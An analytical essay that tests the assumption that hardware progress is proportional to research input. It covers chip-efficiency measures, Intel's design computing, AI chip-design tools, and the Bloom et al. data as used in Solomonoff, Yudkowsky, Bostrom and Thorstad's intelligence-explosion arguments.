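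That would be about as fast as the best decade in Nordhaus's series and much faster than CPU progress since 2005. But Huang's law describes performance per chip, regardless of price, and the unit of performance changes over the series. Dally's chart is labeled as 8-bit operations, but it starts with a chip doing 32-bit operations and ends with one doing 4-bit operations.

A number format sets how many bits a computer uses for each number. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which neural networks often tolerate, and Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* describes a steady move by AI developers to lower precision. Using fewer bits can cut energy use more than proportionally. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists 3.1 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers and 0.2 for two 8-bit ones, so a number a quarter as long needs about a fifteenth of the energy.

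The next largest gain came from instructions that do more work at a time. Fetching an instruction and its data uses about 30 picojoules. A simple instruction uses only 1.5 picojoules for arithmetic, while one that multiplies whole blocks of numbers uses 110, so a much smaller share of its energy goes to overhead.

Dally also lists factors for smaller transistors, larger chips and sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip half of a network's weights. Removing the factors one at a time shows how much each affects the doubling time.

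| What the comparison includes | Gain in 12 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,000-fold | 1.0 year |
| Without the change of number format (32-fold) | 156-fold | 1.6 years |
| Also without sparsity (2-fold) | 78-fold | 1.9 years |
| Also without larger chips (2-fold) | 39-fold | 2.3 years |
| Also without more complex instructions (12.5-fold) | 3-fold | 7.3 years |

The right row depends on the work. A neural network that performs equally well with 4-bit numbers becomes cheaper to run, so the format change counts for machine researchers of that kind. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) errs in the other direction by holding the format at 32 bits, though it notes that AI training typically uses faster, lower-precision calculations. Complex instructions are also a real gain for neural networks, but not for every program. Larger chips are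 different because the buyer has to pay for the extra silicon.

The format gain can't continue for long. Three halvings took Nvidia from 32 bits to 4, and two more would reach a single bit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) calls continued gains of this kind implausible and finds that Huang's law implies nearly twice the progress that the paper itself estimates. A series that includes the format change will therefore show a short doubling time while the change lasts and a longer one afterwards, even if research input and the difficulty of research stay the same.

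On Dally's figures, for example, Nvidia's Blackwell B200 performs 20,000 trillion operations a second, five times as many as the H100. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for a factor of two, so at 8 bits the B200 is 2.5 times as fast. The B200 also consists of two of the largest possible chips joined together, so each chip performs only about 1.25 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100.

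The journalist Joel Hruska argued in 2020 that Huang's law was an illusion that rested on gains from Moore's law. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports an estimate by Nvidia's Dally that manufacturing accounted for only 2.5-fold of a 1,000-fold gain over ten years. But the division between manufacturing and design is somewhat artificial, since specialised circuits also need transistors. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits both rising transistor counts and specialised design. His doubling time is for performance per chip, as in Huang's law, with the number format fixed at 16 bits.

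All these figures describe peak speed, which a chip reaches only if data arrives fast enough. The B200's memory delivers data about 2.4 times as fast as the H100's, so a task limited by memory speed gains much less than the fivefold increase in peak speed. Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) is meant to correct for this by accounting for memory and communication between chips.

Achieved speed can also rise faster than peak speed. In industry training tests that Dally presented in 2023, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been two and a half years earlier, though its peak speed was only 3.2 times as high. Better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. Those software gains lower the cost of computing, but anyone testing a claim about hardware research has to separate them from hardware gains.

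### From two data points to a doubling time

If efficiency rises from x₁ to x₂ over t years, the doubling time is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(x₂/x₁)

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, with the GB300, which buyers were receiving by 2025. The newer chip performs about 200 times as many bit-operations per second and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 200/5.5, or about 36. With t = 9, this gives

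T = 9 × 0.693 / ln 36 ≈ 1.7 years

Ignoring the price would leave the full factor of 200 and shorten the doubling time to 1.2 years. If the P100's figure is for 16-bit operations and the GB300's is for 4-bit ones, not adjusting for the size of the operations would make the gain four times as large.

| Measure | Gain in nine years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations per dollar | 36-fold | 1.7 years |
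| Bit-operations per chip | 200-fold | 1.2 years |
| Operations of any size per dollar | 145-fold | 1.3 years |
| Operations of any size per chip | 800-fold | 0.9 years |

The doubling times for the same two chips differ by almost a factor of two, depending on the measure. Someone who used the measure in the first row for earlier decades and the one in the last row for recent years would wrongly conclude that progress had accelerated.

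### What a test has to explain

The best support for the proportionality assumption comes from the cost of computation before 2005. In Nordhaus's series, the doubling time shortened from 1.9 years in 1945–1980 to 1.1 years after 1980. Most of this change came in one step around 1985, after the doubling time had been lengthening for four decades.

Since then, the doubling time has mostly lengthened. For CPUs it more than doubled after 2005, and for GPUs it rose from 2.1 years to 3.7 after 2015. Computation per joule improved at a nearly steady pace for half a century before its doubling time rose to 2.6 years. Transistor counts doubled roughly every two years for more than three decades, with no sign of the acceleration that Nordhaus found in cost. Only AI chips may have improved faster in the last few years, but the change in method is large enough to account for the difference.

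A relation that fits the record has to account for one large improvement in the 1980s and a slowdown after 2000, when more people and money than ever were going into improving chips.

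## Measuring the research input: people, money and computation

Between 2023 and 2025, Intel's workforce shrank by about a quarter, from 131,000 people to 100,000, while the number of servers in its data centres grew by about a fifth, from 390,000 to 464,000. Intel's *Data Center Strategy* (2023) and its successor, *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025), give these totals for the whole company, not only its research. But for research alone, too, whether the input rose or fell depends on what one counts.

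### What each author counts

Solomonoff measured research input by the number of researchers, c. This starts as the number of creative scientists and engineers who advance computer science, which he estimated at several thousand at most, and grows as machines join them. A machine counts only if it can do a scientist's work, so faster design software leaves c unchanged, however useful it is.

Headcounts are hard to use over several decades. Companies rarely report how many of their engineers do research, and headcounts don't reflect how well equipped those engineers are. Economists therefore often divide research spending by the wage of a skilled researcher, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A company that spends $1 billion when a researcher costs $200,000 a year has an input of 5,000 researchers. If its budget then doubles while wages rise by half, its input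 grows by only a third. Dividing by consumer prices instead would count a pay rise as extra research. Measured against wages, semiconductor research input has grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s.

The third candidate is computation. Spending is a poor guide to it, because the same money buys more computation every year.

Arguments for an intelligence explosion use different research inputs. Yudkowsky in 1996, and Chalmers after him, held the number of researchers fixed and assumed they became faster. Moravec substituted computer speed for c, which is right only once computers do all the research. Tim Tyler, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, argued that each generation of computers already helps people develop the next one faster.

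Past spending and staff numbers are most relevant to Solomonoff's version, because they show what happened when there were more researchers. Nobody has observed researchers thinking a hundred times faster. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argues that speed and numbers are not interchangeable, since ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If so, adding researchers could have a less than proportional effect even if speeding them up had a proportional one.

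### What chip developers compute

A chip begins as code that describes what its circuits should do. Turning that code into a product takes several kinds of calculation. Synopsys, which makes design software, has products for most of them, described in Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

Verification means simulating the design on many test cases and comparing the results with the chip's intended output. Engineers do this so thoroughly because they can't repair a manufactured chip with a software update. According to a 2009 Intel presentation to the HPC User Forum, each chip design involved more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week. By 2025, according to Krishnapura and colleagues, Intel's design engineers were running 308 million jobs of all kinds every week. Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design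 engineer* (2026) reports that verification at Nvidia takes billions of hours of computing a year.

Placement and routing software positions the parts of a circuit and lays out the wires between them. Circuit simulation calculates how signals travel through the transistors, so engineers can find the slowest paths, which limit the speed of the whole chip. Device simulation models the physics of a new kind of transistor before anyone tries to make it.

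The last step before manufacture is computational lithography, in which software designs the photomasks, the patterned plates that factories shine light through to print circuits. In 2013 Intel used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to make features as small as 22 nanometres, so a mask showing the desired pattern would have printed a blur. The software has to calculate a distorted pattern that prints the intended one. According to Nvidia, one set of masks can take 30 million hours of processor time or more, enough to keep 40,000 processors busy for a month, and leading chip factories use tens of billions of hours a year.

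The most detailed public figures on the growth of design computing are in EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel’s 610K Core EDA System* (2013), which draws on interviews with the managers who ran Intel's systems.

| What one counts at Intel | 2009 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design servers | 56,000 | 39,000 | down 30% |
| Yearly spending on servers | tens of millions of dollars | about the same | roughly none |
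| Processor cores | 270,000 | 610,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Computing capacity, in Intel's own unit | 200,000 | 690,000 | 3.5-fold |

One unit of capacity is the work that one 2004 server processor does on Intel's design software. Capacity grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. The 2025 white paper gives yearly growth in the company's computing needs as 30% to 40%, so the rate has probably changed little.

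Growth at 35% a year from 2009 to 2025 would have multiplied capacity by about 120. If progress were strictly proportional to this kind of computation, a doubling time of two years would have fallen to six days. So the computation that engineers use as a tool can't be the right measure of research input.

### Intel with older or newer computers

Computing tools could still have a weaker effect, which Yudkowsky tried to gauge with a thought experiment in a 2008 post. He imagined Intel's engineers working only with computers of the kind available in 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed without learning the technology behind it. He guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second, instead of 18. As far as he knew, neither the speed nor the price of computing limited Intel's research.

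Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about a hundredfold in ten years. If a change that large shifts the doubling time by only a month, the pace of doubling is proportional to computing power to the power of about 0.012, whereas strict proportionality would need an exponent of 1.

A commenter, GenericThinker, objected that Intel could not have designed modern chips on old machines. He said that simulating the company's newest experimental processor on 1998 hardware would have been impossible, and that the factories also needed modern computers. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many slow computers into a cluster and spend more on them, but still only an insignificant part of its income. He conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

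Intel's figures for 2013 allow a rough check of this answer. Nearly all of its 39,000 design servers held two processors, for a total of about 78,000. Matching their capacity with processors from 2004 would have taken 690,000, about nine times as many. If the yearly server bill was $50 million and old processors cost as much as new ones, the bill would have risen to about $450 million. Intel could have afforded that, since it spent about $10.6 billion on research and development that year. Software might have cost more than the servers, because Intel spent about four dollars on design software for every dollar on servers, and suppliers charged by the server.

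But a cluster helps only with work that engineers can divide. It can run hundreds of thousands of separate simulations at once, but it does little to speed up a single long one. EnterpriseTech reports that most design programs used one processor core at a time, and that spreading a logic simulation over eight cores made it at best 2.3 times as fast. An eight-core processor from 2012 had 25 units of capacity, so each core was about three times as fast as a processor from 2004. Intel's engineers often submitted a design in the evening to see the failures the next morning. On the older machines, a ten-hour run would have taken about 31 hours, adding a day's wait to each round of corrections.

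The former Intel engineer thought that progress was close to linear in computing power partly because Intel usually couldn't use more processors in place of faster ones. He explained that programs that run well on many processors are hard to write and even harder to change. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on physical simulations.

Another commenter questioned the engineer's theory because processors had almost stopped getting faster at single tasks by then. If single-task speed had been limiting progress, Moore's law should have slowed, or sped up if better parallel software let companies buy more speed. It would have continued unchanged only if the software had improved at exactly the right rate. Transistor counts stayed close to their trend for years afterwards, which suggests that single-task speed had not been the main constraint on them.

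Hanson objected to the question itself. He wrote that a loop in which each factor encourages the next need not accelerate, and that Yudkowsky seemed to switch between two meanings of "recursion", Yudkowsky's word for such feedback. Yudkowsky answered by comparing two versions of Intel, one that would slow down dramatically with worse computers and one that would hardly slow down. Feedback from computers might explain why progress was exponential in the first case, but the second needed another explanation, perhaps that Intel spent whatever it took to achieve a certain percentage improvement. Hanson replied that he didn't know where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. Estimating an exponent answers this complaint by replacing both words with a number.

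Intel's budget gives another estimate of the exponent. Servers and design software together can't have cost much more than $500 million, or about 5% of research spending. An economic rule of thumb is that a company that divides its budget sensibly spends on each input roughly in proportion to how strongly output responds to it. That would put the exponent at about 0.05. A hundredfold increase in computing power would then raise the pace of progress by a quarter and cut the doubling time from 18 months to about 14. This estimate is very rough, but much closer to Yudkowsky's guess than to the engineer's.

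All three estimates concern Intel alone. Tyler pointed out that Intel's chips also help the people who write its design software and build its other equipment. Taking modern computers away from those people as well would do more damage than taking them away from Intel alone.

### Being necessary and setting the pace

GenericThinker could be right that modern chips need modern computers, even if Yudkowsky is also right that faster ones would change little. Suppose that engineers spend 20% of an 18-month design cycle, or 3.6 months, waiting for computers. Machines a hundred times faster would remove almost all of the waiting and shorten the cycle to about 14.4 months, after which more speed would make no noticeable difference. Machines a hundred times slower would stretch the waiting to 30 years, although engineers would avoid most of that delay by choosing simpler designs. The example still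 shows why Yudkowsky's two guesses, one month either way, are probably too symmetrical.

According to the former Intel engineer, design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Without computers, the cycles would probably have become much longer. Comparing only computing power and cycle length would miss this effect, because the extra computation went into keeping up with harder problems.

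When computers do the researchers' work, the remaining 14.4 months can shrink as well. A computer that runs twice as fast spends half as long deciding what to try next, designing the circuit and working out why a test failed. Only work that doesn't depend on the computer's speed, such as physical experiments and manufacturing, takes as long as before. This is why Solomonoff could leave design software out of c and count artificial scientists in full. Current AI systems that design circuits fall somewhere between design software and artificial scientists.

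### What AI has contributed so far

Google's AlphaChip learns by trial and error where to place the blocks of a chip, but it doesn't decide what the blocks do. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip placed more of the layout in each new generation of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and used less wire than Google's engineers did.

Researchers have argued about the evidence since Google described the method in Nature in 2021. Critics, including the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, said that the article left out details needed to reproduce the method, and that established software produced layouts that were at least as good. Google's researchers replied that the critics had skipped training the system on earlier chips and had given it too little computing power. Google uses the layouts in its own products, so they are good enough to manufacture.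 But comparing them with human engineers' layouts can't show whether the best conventional software would have done as well.

In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer code and automatic tests select the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the system's first contribution to a TPU was to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Google DeepMind (2026) later described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design and reported that the next generation of TPUs would contain a circuit it had proposed.

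Researchers at Berkeley used AlphaEvolve to build ArchAgent, which looks for better rules for what a processor discards when its fast memory is full. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that ArchAgent took two days to find a rule that improved performance on Google's workloads by 5.3% over the best earlier one. On a set of tests that researchers had worked on for years, it took 18 days to gain a further 0.9%. Gains may be much harder to find where people have already searched thoroughly.

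Among manufactured chips, the best evidence comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first processor for running language models. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the circuit area of two of the chip's main units by 13% and 10%. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* gives the company's earlier figures of 8% and 10%. It also reports much larger gains for single circuits, including a 56% improvement in one multiplier. The percentage gains are smaller for a unit than for a single circuit because each circuit is only part of the unit, and they are smaller still for the whole chip.

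OpenAI's models also improved parts of AMD's main graphics processor by up to 14% over versions that AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less than five months. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, a year of progress would be 41%, so OpenAI is presumably comparing the gain with what engineers achieve in a year by redesigning circuits, without a new manufacturing process.

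Other groups have let AI agents carry out most of a project. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that took 12 hours to turn a 219-word specification into a processor layout ready for manufacture. The processor performs about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that an improved version had designed an accelerator for language models in 80 hours. Krishna, Krishna and Chin say an ordinary chip project costs more than $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months, though such a project has to deliver a far more complete product.

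The second project also ran short of tool computation. The agent had so few simulation servers that it could test its accelerator only on text 64 tokens (word fragments) long, although the developers wanted to try 32,000. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work, while the agents ran 115 simulations, built 40 versions for a reprogrammable chip and tested four on a real circuit board. Machine researchers need simulations as much as human researchers do. If they think faster, they will also need simulations faster, so a shortage that hardly affects human engineers could limit how quickly machine researchers make progress.

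The start-up Architect Labs went furthest in leaving the design to AI. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and AI did nearly all the rest in under two weeks. So far, Redwood exists only on a reprogrammable chip. The claimed figure of 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia product is a projection for a manufactured version.

Suppliers of design software also advertise large savings in engineering time. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) points out that the figures all come from the suppliers or their customers and often measure different things against different baselines. So the figures can't be averaged into a general speed-up.

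Headcounts are a less reliable measure of research input when AI helps design chips. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team averaged fewer than 100 people, although its partner Broadcom did much of the physical design. If AI did work that once took several hundred people, counting only the people would understate the input. This hardly affects most of the historical record, because AI played little part in chip design before 2020.

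### Which gains bring the next chip sooner

A smaller circuit or a better memory rule improves the chip that contains it, but doesn't make the next chip arrive earlier. AI can do that only by shortening a step that holds up the rest of the work.

Jalapeño went from the first circuit code to tape-out, the release of a finished design to the factory, in nine months. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this step used to take 18 months to two years. The saving looks smaller when measured over the whole project. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members to tape-out, slightly less than the low end of the usual 18 months to two years.

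Only part of the saving is due to AI. OpenAI (2026) also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, and Broadcom's experience. Ho adds that the team avoided difficult new techniques such as stacking chips. He expects AI to make other projects faster, but wouldn't promise that they could be finished in nine months.

AI has also saved time after tape-out. When the first chips came back from the factory, OpenAI's models wrote software to test them. Infobae reports that the speed of one important calculation rose from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical speed in about 40 hours. This is a software improvement, but it can bring a new chip into full use sooner.

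In lithography, the saving comes from faster computers. Nvidia says its software and graphics processors cut the calculation for one photomask from several weeks to eight hours (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Tackles Chipmaking Process, Claims 40X Speed Up with cuLitho*, 2023). The company later reported a further doubling of speed from generative AI (Data Center Dynamics). Since a factory can't start production without masks, a faster calculation can directly shorten the time to the next chip. Here better hardware speeds up the production of hardware, much as Tyler described, though only at one step.

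Mistakes can cancel such savings, because a faulty chip has to be revised and manufactured again. In a 2026 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents had a chip that worked the first time, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development*. Harry Foster, who leads the research, warned against attributing the fall to any single cause. But there is no sign in these figures that AI tools have yet reduced the industry's need for redesigns.

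Even a flawless chip design may have to wait for better technology to build it. Ho doubts that OpenAI will complete nine-month projects back to back, because the underlying technology won't be ready and a 2% better chip wouldn't justify replacing a fleet. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, it should improve by about 30% in nine months. Redesigning circuits has so far improved parts of a chip by 8% to 14%, so most of the 30% would have to come from elsewhere, including new manufacturing processes and faster memory.

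## Testing the claim against the historical record

Solomonoff's second equation assumes that each added researcher contributes as much as the one before and that progress never gets harder. Testing these assumptions against data requires an equation with an adjustable parameter for each.

### An equation with two free exponents

Economists have used such an equation since the 1990s:

(dx/dt)/x = a·c^λ·x^(−β)

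The left side is the growth rate of hardware efficiency x, c is research input, and the constant a sets the initial growth rate. The duplication exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to more research input at one time. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, perhaps because researchers repeat one another's work. The difficulty exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves. If β = 0.2, the same input produces about a quarter of the original growth rate once hardware is a thousand times more efficient. The proportionality assumption is the case λ = 1 and β = 0.

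Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace the equation to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. They note that Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0. Romer's model in effect applies Solomonoff's assumption to an entire economy.

Suppose that efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, g_x and g_c. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Taking its logarithm and differentiating with respect to time gives

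λ·g_c − β·g_x = 0, and therefore r = λ/β = g_x/g_c

The returns to research effort, r, are thus the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, and one can look up both rates. If efficiency grows five times as fast as input, r is 5. Input then has to rise by about 15% with each doubling of efficiency to keep the doubling time constant.

But a steady trend determines only the ratio. The first three rows below fit a two-year doubling time equally well if research input grows a fifth as fast as efficiency. The last row, in which research has no effect, also fits. The rows differ in what would happen if research input suddenly doubled.

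| λ | β | r | Doubling time just after input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 5 | 22 months |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 24 months |

Only a period in which input departed from its trend could distinguish between these rows. A steady trend can still rule out the proportionality assumption, because with β = 0 and λ = 1 any growth in input must shorten the doubling time.

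### Eighteen times the effort for the same doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the growth rates of both research output and research input for Moore's law between 1971 and 2014. They measured output as the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by a steady 35% a year, doubling every two years. To measure input, they added up the research spending of the main chip makers and their equipment suppliers, then divided each year's total by the wage of a highly skilled worker.

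Input measured this way rose 18-fold, or about 6.7% a year. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the input, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting value, halving roughly every ten years. Dividing 35% by 6.7% gives an r of about 5.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. The baseline includes all research by these companies, some of which make many products besides chips. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to isolate semiconductor research, the rise in input shrank from 18-fold to 8-fold. Counting only Intel, or Intel and AMD, makes productivity fall much faster than in the baseline. Bloom and colleagues also allowed for duplicated work, which makes the fall smaller. With λ = 0.5, for instance, an 18-fold rise in input counts as a 4.2-fold rise in effective research, and productivity still falls by a factor of 4.2.

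Some critics object to the unit in which Bloom and colleagues count progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why a large rise in researchers should be surprising after 25 doublings, when the next doubling means going from chips 32 million times as dense as in 1970 to chips 64 million times as dense. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, show that the choice of unit reverses the result. Research productivity fell 18-fold if an idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number, because the industry added transistors 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971 with 18 times the researchers.

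This is a fair complaint about the word "ideas", but it doesn't affect a test of the proportionality assumption, which is a claim about percentage growth. Guzey and colleagues accept that the shape of an idea is irrelevant to whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues replied that they had set out to answer that question.

Jones pointed out in the 1990s that research effort was rising steeply while productivity growth in the economy stayed roughly constant, which contradicts Romer's model. Defenders of the model replied that the extra researchers might be spread over more products, leaving the number per product unchanged. Yet Moore's law is a single product line, and research effort on it rose 18-fold. By 2018, Romer, the economist best known for the assumption, had given it up for the economy as a whole. He told the economist Tyler Cowen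 in an interview that year that his model had predicted much too fast an acceleration as the number of researchers grew, and that Jones was right to add something to offset it.

### What strict proportionality would have predicted

If the rate of doubling were strictly proportional to research input, the 18-fold rise in input between 1971 and 2014 would have cut the doubling time from two years to about 40 days. Input averaged nearly six times its starting level over that period, so the industry should have achieved about 126 doublings, but it achieved only about 21.

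The assumption fits the historical record no better when applied backwards from 2014. If 18 units of input gave a two-year doubling time in 2014, the single unit available in 1971 should have given a doubling time of 36 years.

With β = 0, the equation fits only if λ is almost zero. Even if the pace had risen by a quarter between 1971 and 2014 and errors in the data had hidden the change, λ would be only about 0.08. An eighteenfold increase in research would then have barely sped up progress, which is hard to believe given that the industry kept paying for it. A positive β is a more natural explanation, in which the extra effort did speed up research but the problems became harder at about the same rate.

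Unlike transistor counts, computation per dollar improved faster for a time. Nordhaus's doubling time fell from 1.9 years before 1980 to 1.1 years afterwards. Under strict proportionality, a 1.7-fold rise in input could explain that change, and input growing at 6.7% a year rises that much in eight years. So someone looking at the record in the early 1990s could reasonably have found it consistent with the assumption. But input kept rising, and the doubling time for CPUs more than doubled after 2005.

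The value of r also depends on the measure chosen. Nordhaus's cost figures imply about 26 doublings between 1971 and 2006. If input grew by 6.7% a year throughout, r would be nearly 8. The same calculation gives an r of 3 at the slower pace that Coyle and Hampton found for CPUs in 2005–2015.

Using engineers' computation as the input gives an even more absurd result over four decades than the six days calculated for Intel. At one doubling every two years, a fixed budget buys about a million times as much computation after 40 years. If the rate of progress were strictly proportional to computation, a two-year doubling time would fall to about one minute.

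Defenders of the argument reasonably reject this version, since the computers of those 40 years were only tools. But if computation counts only when it replaces a researcher, the record before about 2020 contains almost no cases of what the claim describes, so it cannot support the claim either. The objection also doesn't affect the first calculation, since Solomonoff's c includes people, and an 18-fold rise in people and their equipment should have visibly changed the doubling time.

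### Bostrom's inference and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same historical trend as evidence for an explosion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he writes the rate at which a system's intelligence I changes as

dI/dt = D/R

where D is what he calls optimization power, the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one further unit of intelligence. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the passage in which Bostrom estimates R. Bostrom supposes that people apply roughly constant effort and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software.

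The rest is algebra. A fixed doubling time means that dI/dt = kI, where k is ln 2 divided by 18 months. If D is constant and equal to 1, then R must be 1/(kI). Each unit of intelligence gets easier to add as the system improves. Putting this back into the first equation for any level of effort gives dI/dt = kDI, or

(dI/dt)/I = kD

This is Solomonoff's second equation with design effort in place of the research community. Bostrom arrived at strict proportionality by assuming the effort behind the trend had been constant.

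In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These times follow if people contribute a constant effort while the system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, starting at the same level as theirs. The growth rate is then k(1 + I), the equation Moravec had used for people and computers working together.

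Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, citing the 18-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues found. Correcting the premise changes the result in a definite way. With r = 5, effort rose in proportion to I^0.2 along the historical trend, so R fell in proportion to I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1). The growth equation becomes

(dI/dt)/I = kD·I^(−0.2)

which is the general equation with λ = 1 and β = 0.2. Bostrom's step from the trend to strict proportionality therefore fails.

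Thorstad draws the stronger conclusion that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has been increasing, and that Bostrom's model with corrected premises would not even give exponential growth. The effort needed for a doubling did rise 18-fold, but Bostrom defined recalcitrance per unit, not per doubling, and the effort needed to add one transistor fell about 64,000-fold. The rise in effort per doubling therefore doesn't by itself support Thorstad's conclusion.

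Thorstad's argument depends on his second objection, that capability rose much less than hardware did. Transistor counts went from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence rises by equal steps while effort grows exponentially, each step takes more effort than the last, and Bostrom's argument fails.

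How much this proves depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings, for example, are designed so that a fixed gap between two players means the same chance of winning at every level. Each equal rise in rating therefore multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. Whether to call a steady rise linear or exponential improvement is partly a matter of taste, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

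The hardware argument can avoid the problem because it needs only machine researchers of some fixed ability that become cheaper or faster as hardware improves. A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* suggests that the strongest arguments for an explosion concern the price of a year of research work and don't rely on any measure of intelligence. Thorstad's second objection then has little force against claims about hardware, but his first still applies in full.

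He also argues that handing the research to machines would not remove the difficulty. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Human research slows partly because people struggle to keep up with a large body of knowledge, and machines might do better at that, but the remaining discoveries are equally hard for anyone to make. In the notation used here, β is a property of the problem, whoever does the research.

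Some of Thorstad's readers took him to mean that rising difficulty rules out acceleration. The same commenter on Kruus's summary pointed out that research output can grow faster than difficulty, so progress can speed up even as each doubling gets harder. In a similar exchange after Harris's summary of the paper, neither side still defended strict proportionality. One participant noted that standard growth models with strongly diminishing returns still predict accelerating growth if machines can replace workers and the economy can keep producing more of them. Another answered that the paper treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and calls for an argument strong enough to outweigh all five.

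### Researchers who never thought faster

Yudkowsky's reply, which he published in 2013, before either Bostrom's book or Thorstad's paper, is that human brains of essentially constant design produced all the technology in the historical record. Fitting an equation to changes in the number of researchers therefore gives no direct evidence about changes in their speed.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in each generation of chips, but writes that this investment grew more slowly than computing power. He notes, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, that Intel would have needed 343 million employees for its workforce to keep pace with its chips.

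Yudkowsky borrows an argument from economics to explain why a past trend may be a poor guide here. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas warned that a long-standing relationship between unemployment and inflation would shift once central banks tried to exploit it, because people would change their expectations. Reliable forecasts needed to rest on the causes behind the relationship. Yudkowsky regards Moore's law as a similar surface pattern, which results from the difficulty of improving chips and the ability of the people doing so, and would change if their ability changed.

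Hanson took the opposite view in his debates with Yudkowsky. He was wary of new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to extend measured curves. "Difficulty" is such an abstraction, since nobody observes it and any estimate of β depends on the chosen equation. But extending Moore's law unchanged also assumes something about difficulty, as Kurzweil's answer to Yudkowsky showed.

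Yudkowsky also argues that if chips became harder to improve so quickly that faster researchers couldn't accelerate progress, human engineers should have managed less than exponential improvement. Taken literally, this assumes a constant human workforce, but most of the argument still holds if the workforce grows. If r were 1, roughly the value at which acceleration stops once computers do the research, efficiency would have grown only as fast as input, by about 7% a year, and an 18-fold rise in effort would have produced an 18-fold improvement. Transistor counts actually rose more than a millionfold.

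It is harder to say whether his reply saves the proportionality assumption itself. Suppose that the pace depends on the researchers' speed s and their number n separately:

(dx/dt)/x = a·s·n^λ·x^(−β)

Here the researchers' speed counts in full, but their number may count for less. In the historical record s is always 1, so the data constrain only λ and β. With r = 5, β must be a fifth of λ. If extra people contribute in full (λ = 1), then β = 0.2 and each doubling needs 15% more thought than the last. If extra people contribute very little (λ = 0.1), then β = 0.02 and each doubling needs only 1.4% more thought. Progress would then be nearly proportional to the researchers' speed, as Yudkowsky's 1996 argument requires.

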